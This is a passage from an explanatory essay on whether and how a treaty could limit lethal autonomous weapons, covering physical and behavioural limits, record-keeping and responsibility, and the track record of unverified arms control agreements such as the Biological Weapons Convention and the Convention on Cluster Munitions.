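Lamberth and Scharre suggest this exchange in a milder form. A treaty could limit features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload, and let states install whatever software they like. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could prohibit all armed small drones. Several Cold War treaties took the same approach. The INF Treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, because a ban on nuclear missiles alone would have been harder to check.

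A treaty could ban armed drones lighter than 25 kilograms, and an inspector would need only a scale to check compliance. But an army with 9,500 piloted drones of this size and 500 that could choose their own targets would have to scrap all 10,000. Ukraine, which has used piloted drones to make up for a shortage of artillery shells, would be very unlikely to accept the ban while its war with Russia lasts. The ban would also not cover the Harpy, which weighs well over 100 kilograms, or any cruise missile that picks its own targets.

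Manufacturers could evade the limit by building a 26-kilogram drone. States have exploited this kind of wording before. Lamberth and Scharre recall that the rules in force before the First World War banned poison gas only when armies delivered it in projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically permitted because its soldiers released the gas from canisters.

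Small drones also fail the requirement that the feature be hard to change. A soldier can attach a grenade to a commercial drone in minutes, so a state could keep thousands of unarmed drones for surveying or crop spraying and arm them when war came. Drafters would have to restrict civilian drones too, or accept that the limit might last only until the fighting started.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses both visible and hidden features to define what it prohibits. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions but exempts those with fewer than ten, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic features that destroy or deactivate it if it fails to explode. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions, but whether one can pick out a single vehicle depends on its sensors and software, as with a drone. The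 ICRC classes munitions of this kind as autonomous weapons, so the exemption requires an ability that a LAWS treaty would restrict.

Limits on a weapon's behaviour can apply regardless of what controls it. Lamberth and Scharre mention rules on how uncrewed naval vessels should act near other ships. If the rule is to stay 500 metres away, a boat that comes within 200 has broken it, whether a sailor or a program was steering, and the other ship's radar can prove it. Such rules suit encounters at sea in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid an accident. They would not help with behaviour that no rival can observe, such as the use of AI in nuclear command and control. An owner could also change a boat's behaviour with a software update.

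### Investigations, records and responsibility

A treaty could also impose duties after an attack instead of regulating the weapon itself. If a missile destroys a school, a duty to investigate can apply immediately, before anyone knows whether a person or a program made the mistake. States already accept a similar rule for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, and the victim does not have to prove fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

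Automatic compensation would be harder to arrange in war, because the law allows some attacks that kill civilians and usually requires no compensation for them. If states owed it only for attacks by autonomous weapons, each would have a reason to claim that a person had chosen the target. If they owed it for all attacks, nobody would have to establish whether a person or a machine had chosen the target, but a state at war would have to pay for every civilian its forces harmed.

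Criminal responsibility depends even more on who made the choice. A pilot who knowingly attacks a bus full of civilians commits a war crime. If software misclassified the bus as a troop carrier, investigators have to ask what the person who launched the drone knew about the software's mistakes. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but that rule does not apply here because software cannot commit a crime.

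The ICRC's position paper offers a partial solution. It treats an attack by an autonomous weapon as beginning when a person activates the weapon, and requires that person to make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander who sends a drone to watch a road for six hours would be responsible for anything it hits in the fifth hour that he could reasonably have foreseen. Investigators would need to find out what he knew about the drone and the road, but would not need to understand the trained model.

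Investigators would still need to know which mode the drone was in. If it was autonomous, they should examine the commander's decision to launch it, and if not, the pilot's decision to attack. An army could exploit the doubt by blaming the software when investigators question the pilot, and the pilot when they question the commander. In a network of sensors and weapons, investigators would also have to find out which components were involved in that attack, because EJIL: Talk! points out that this can change with the circumstances.

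Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in the March draft under which responsibility cannot pass to machines. That principle prevents a state from blaming the drone, but it doesn't identify the person responsible, which records might do. The July draft required LAWS to be traceable, meaning that someone could reconstruct afterwards what the system had done. The ICRC considered that paragraph essential, but the final report does not mention traceability, according to Human Rights Watch.

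A treaty with a strong duty to keep records could reverse the burden of proof. If a drone killed a person and its owner could not produce a sealed record of a human choosing that target, the attack would count as autonomous. Like SALT II's rule for missiles of a tested type, this replaces a fact that nobody can establish with one that the parties can check. It would penalize armies that follow the rules but lose data. If an army made 1,000 piloted attacks on soldiers and jamming or damage destroyed 5 percent of the records, the army would appear to have committed 50 violations. The parties could tolerate a certain rate of missing records, but a cheat could then hide autonomous attacks within that allowance.

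### Treaties without inspections

Even if every rule depends to some extent on knowing what controls a weapon, states could still adopt one and accept that they will often be unable to check compliance. States have often accepted agreements without oversight. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. Some agreements have an independent body verify it, others only have states report on themselves or consult one another, and nearly 40 percent, or about 50 agreements, have no oversight. This count doesn't measure how well the agreements work, and three examples have very different records.

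| Agreement | Checks | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspections; voluntary reports | The Soviet Union, a party, ran a large secret weapons programme |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | None | No confirmed violation |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Annual reports; no routine inspections | No confirmed use by a party as of 2025; heavy use by states outside it |

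The Soviet violation is the worst of the three. The Soviet Union ratified the biological weapons treaty in 1975 while expanding a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Other parties could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A defector described the programme to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology, which is hard to tell from ordinary industry.

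The protocol on blinding lasers has done much better, although its central distinction is just as hard to check. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on power. A laser built to dazzle cameras might also blind a soldier, which the protocol permits as a side effect. An investigator looking into a soldier's blinding would therefore have to find out what the laser's designers intended. Lamberth and Scharre call the ban successful so far. The ICRC attributes the ban's success to timing, since no army had yet fielded such weapons. Armies also had little need for them, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot that enemy instead.

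Neither advantage applies to autonomous drones. Armies have fielded them, and they keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. The ICRC still sees a chance to act early on weapons that target people, because current autonomous weapons mostly attack objects. If the account of the Ukrainian tests near Chasiv Yar is accurate, that chance may already be ending.

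More than 100 states have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but not the United States, Russia, China or Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, which did not violate the convention because neither is a party. Lithuania withdrew in March 2025 because it wanted the option of using them against a Russian invasion. The convention has restrained its members fairly well, but most of them needed the weapon less than the states that stayed out.

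### Whether unverified rules are worth having

Wan and colleagues, who work with the treaty database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, argue that the cluster munitions norm has done real damage to the reputations of states that use the weapon, including those that never signed the treaty banning it. They don't measure this damage, which was evidently too small to stop Russia or Ukraine from using cluster munitions. The risk of such damage can still matter if it makes a government hesitate, use a weapon less often or keep it out of its standard equipment.

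An attack can damage a state's reputation only if other people can tell what the state did. A cluster munition leaves unexploded bomblets that a farmer can photograph and an expert can identify. A drone's wreckage seldom shows as clearly whether a person or software chose the target, so a government could plausibly deny that any particular attack on people was autonomous.

Dodge and Hochberg think that unverified limits would do harm. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home while China's ruling party made sure that Chinese organisations ignored it. Research that Lamberth and Scharre cite gives this some support. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the law of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, but that democracies' domestic institutions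 made them somewhat more likely to keep complying.

The size of the disadvantage depends on the rule. Suppose 30 of every 100 piloted drones get through an enemy's jamming and other defences, and 60 of every 100 drones that find their own targets do. An army that gave up autonomous attacks would need twice as many drones as a cheating enemy to hit the same number of targets. If the treaty prohibited only autonomous attacks on people, the army could still use autonomous drones against tanks and radars, so its disadvantage would be smaller.

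Dodge and Hochberg support their argument with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. But they acknowledge that other governments knew about those violations and lacked the will to respond. Better verification would not have solved that problem. They would prefer that the United States and its allies deny rivals advanced chips and other inputs, but this approach also depends on detecting evasion. They describe current enforcement as leaky and report that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

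Lamberth and Scharre object that nobody can count and cap general-purpose AI. This is a good argument against a ceiling on military AI but a poor one against a rule on targets, which caps nothing. They compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. That ban would not have been feasible, but governments did agree to prohibit exploding bullets without trying to limit chemistry. A rule against autonomous attacks on people could likewise be workable without limiting AI in general, though without verification it would bind only the states that honestly complied.

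Morrow's finding points to another danger if neither side can tell an autonomous attack from a piloted one. A cheat may escape any response, but a false rumour could also end an agreement that both sides are keeping. Restraint in war usually lasts because each side expects the other to answer a violation in kind, so each has to be able to recognise one. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the mutual restraint on bombing cities ended. Even a treaty without inspections would therefore benefit from a way to share evidence about disputed attacks.

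Waiting for a verifiable treaty could leave states without any rule for a long time. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They expect states to accept inspections only when they trust one another somewhat and have a great deal to lose from undetected cheating. States could instead adopt a simple rule now and strengthen it later, as they did with landmines. They restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and prohibited anti-personnel mines in 1997. However, later strengthening may not happen. The parties to the biological weapons treaty have still not agreed on inspections after half a century.

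Countries meeting in Geneva may be unable to agree on even a simple rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the Review Conference's last night, delegates were considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 that phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate". The expert group may still discuss the ICRC's rules, but any party can block them.

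Løvold and Wan and colleagues therefore propose that supporters work outside the Convention. The cluster munitions treaty came from such a process. Governments agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. A treaty made this way could contain the declarations and inspections that Russia, the United States or Türkiye would probably reject. Its members would have to decide whether to accept those burdens while the main producers of autonomous weapons did not join.
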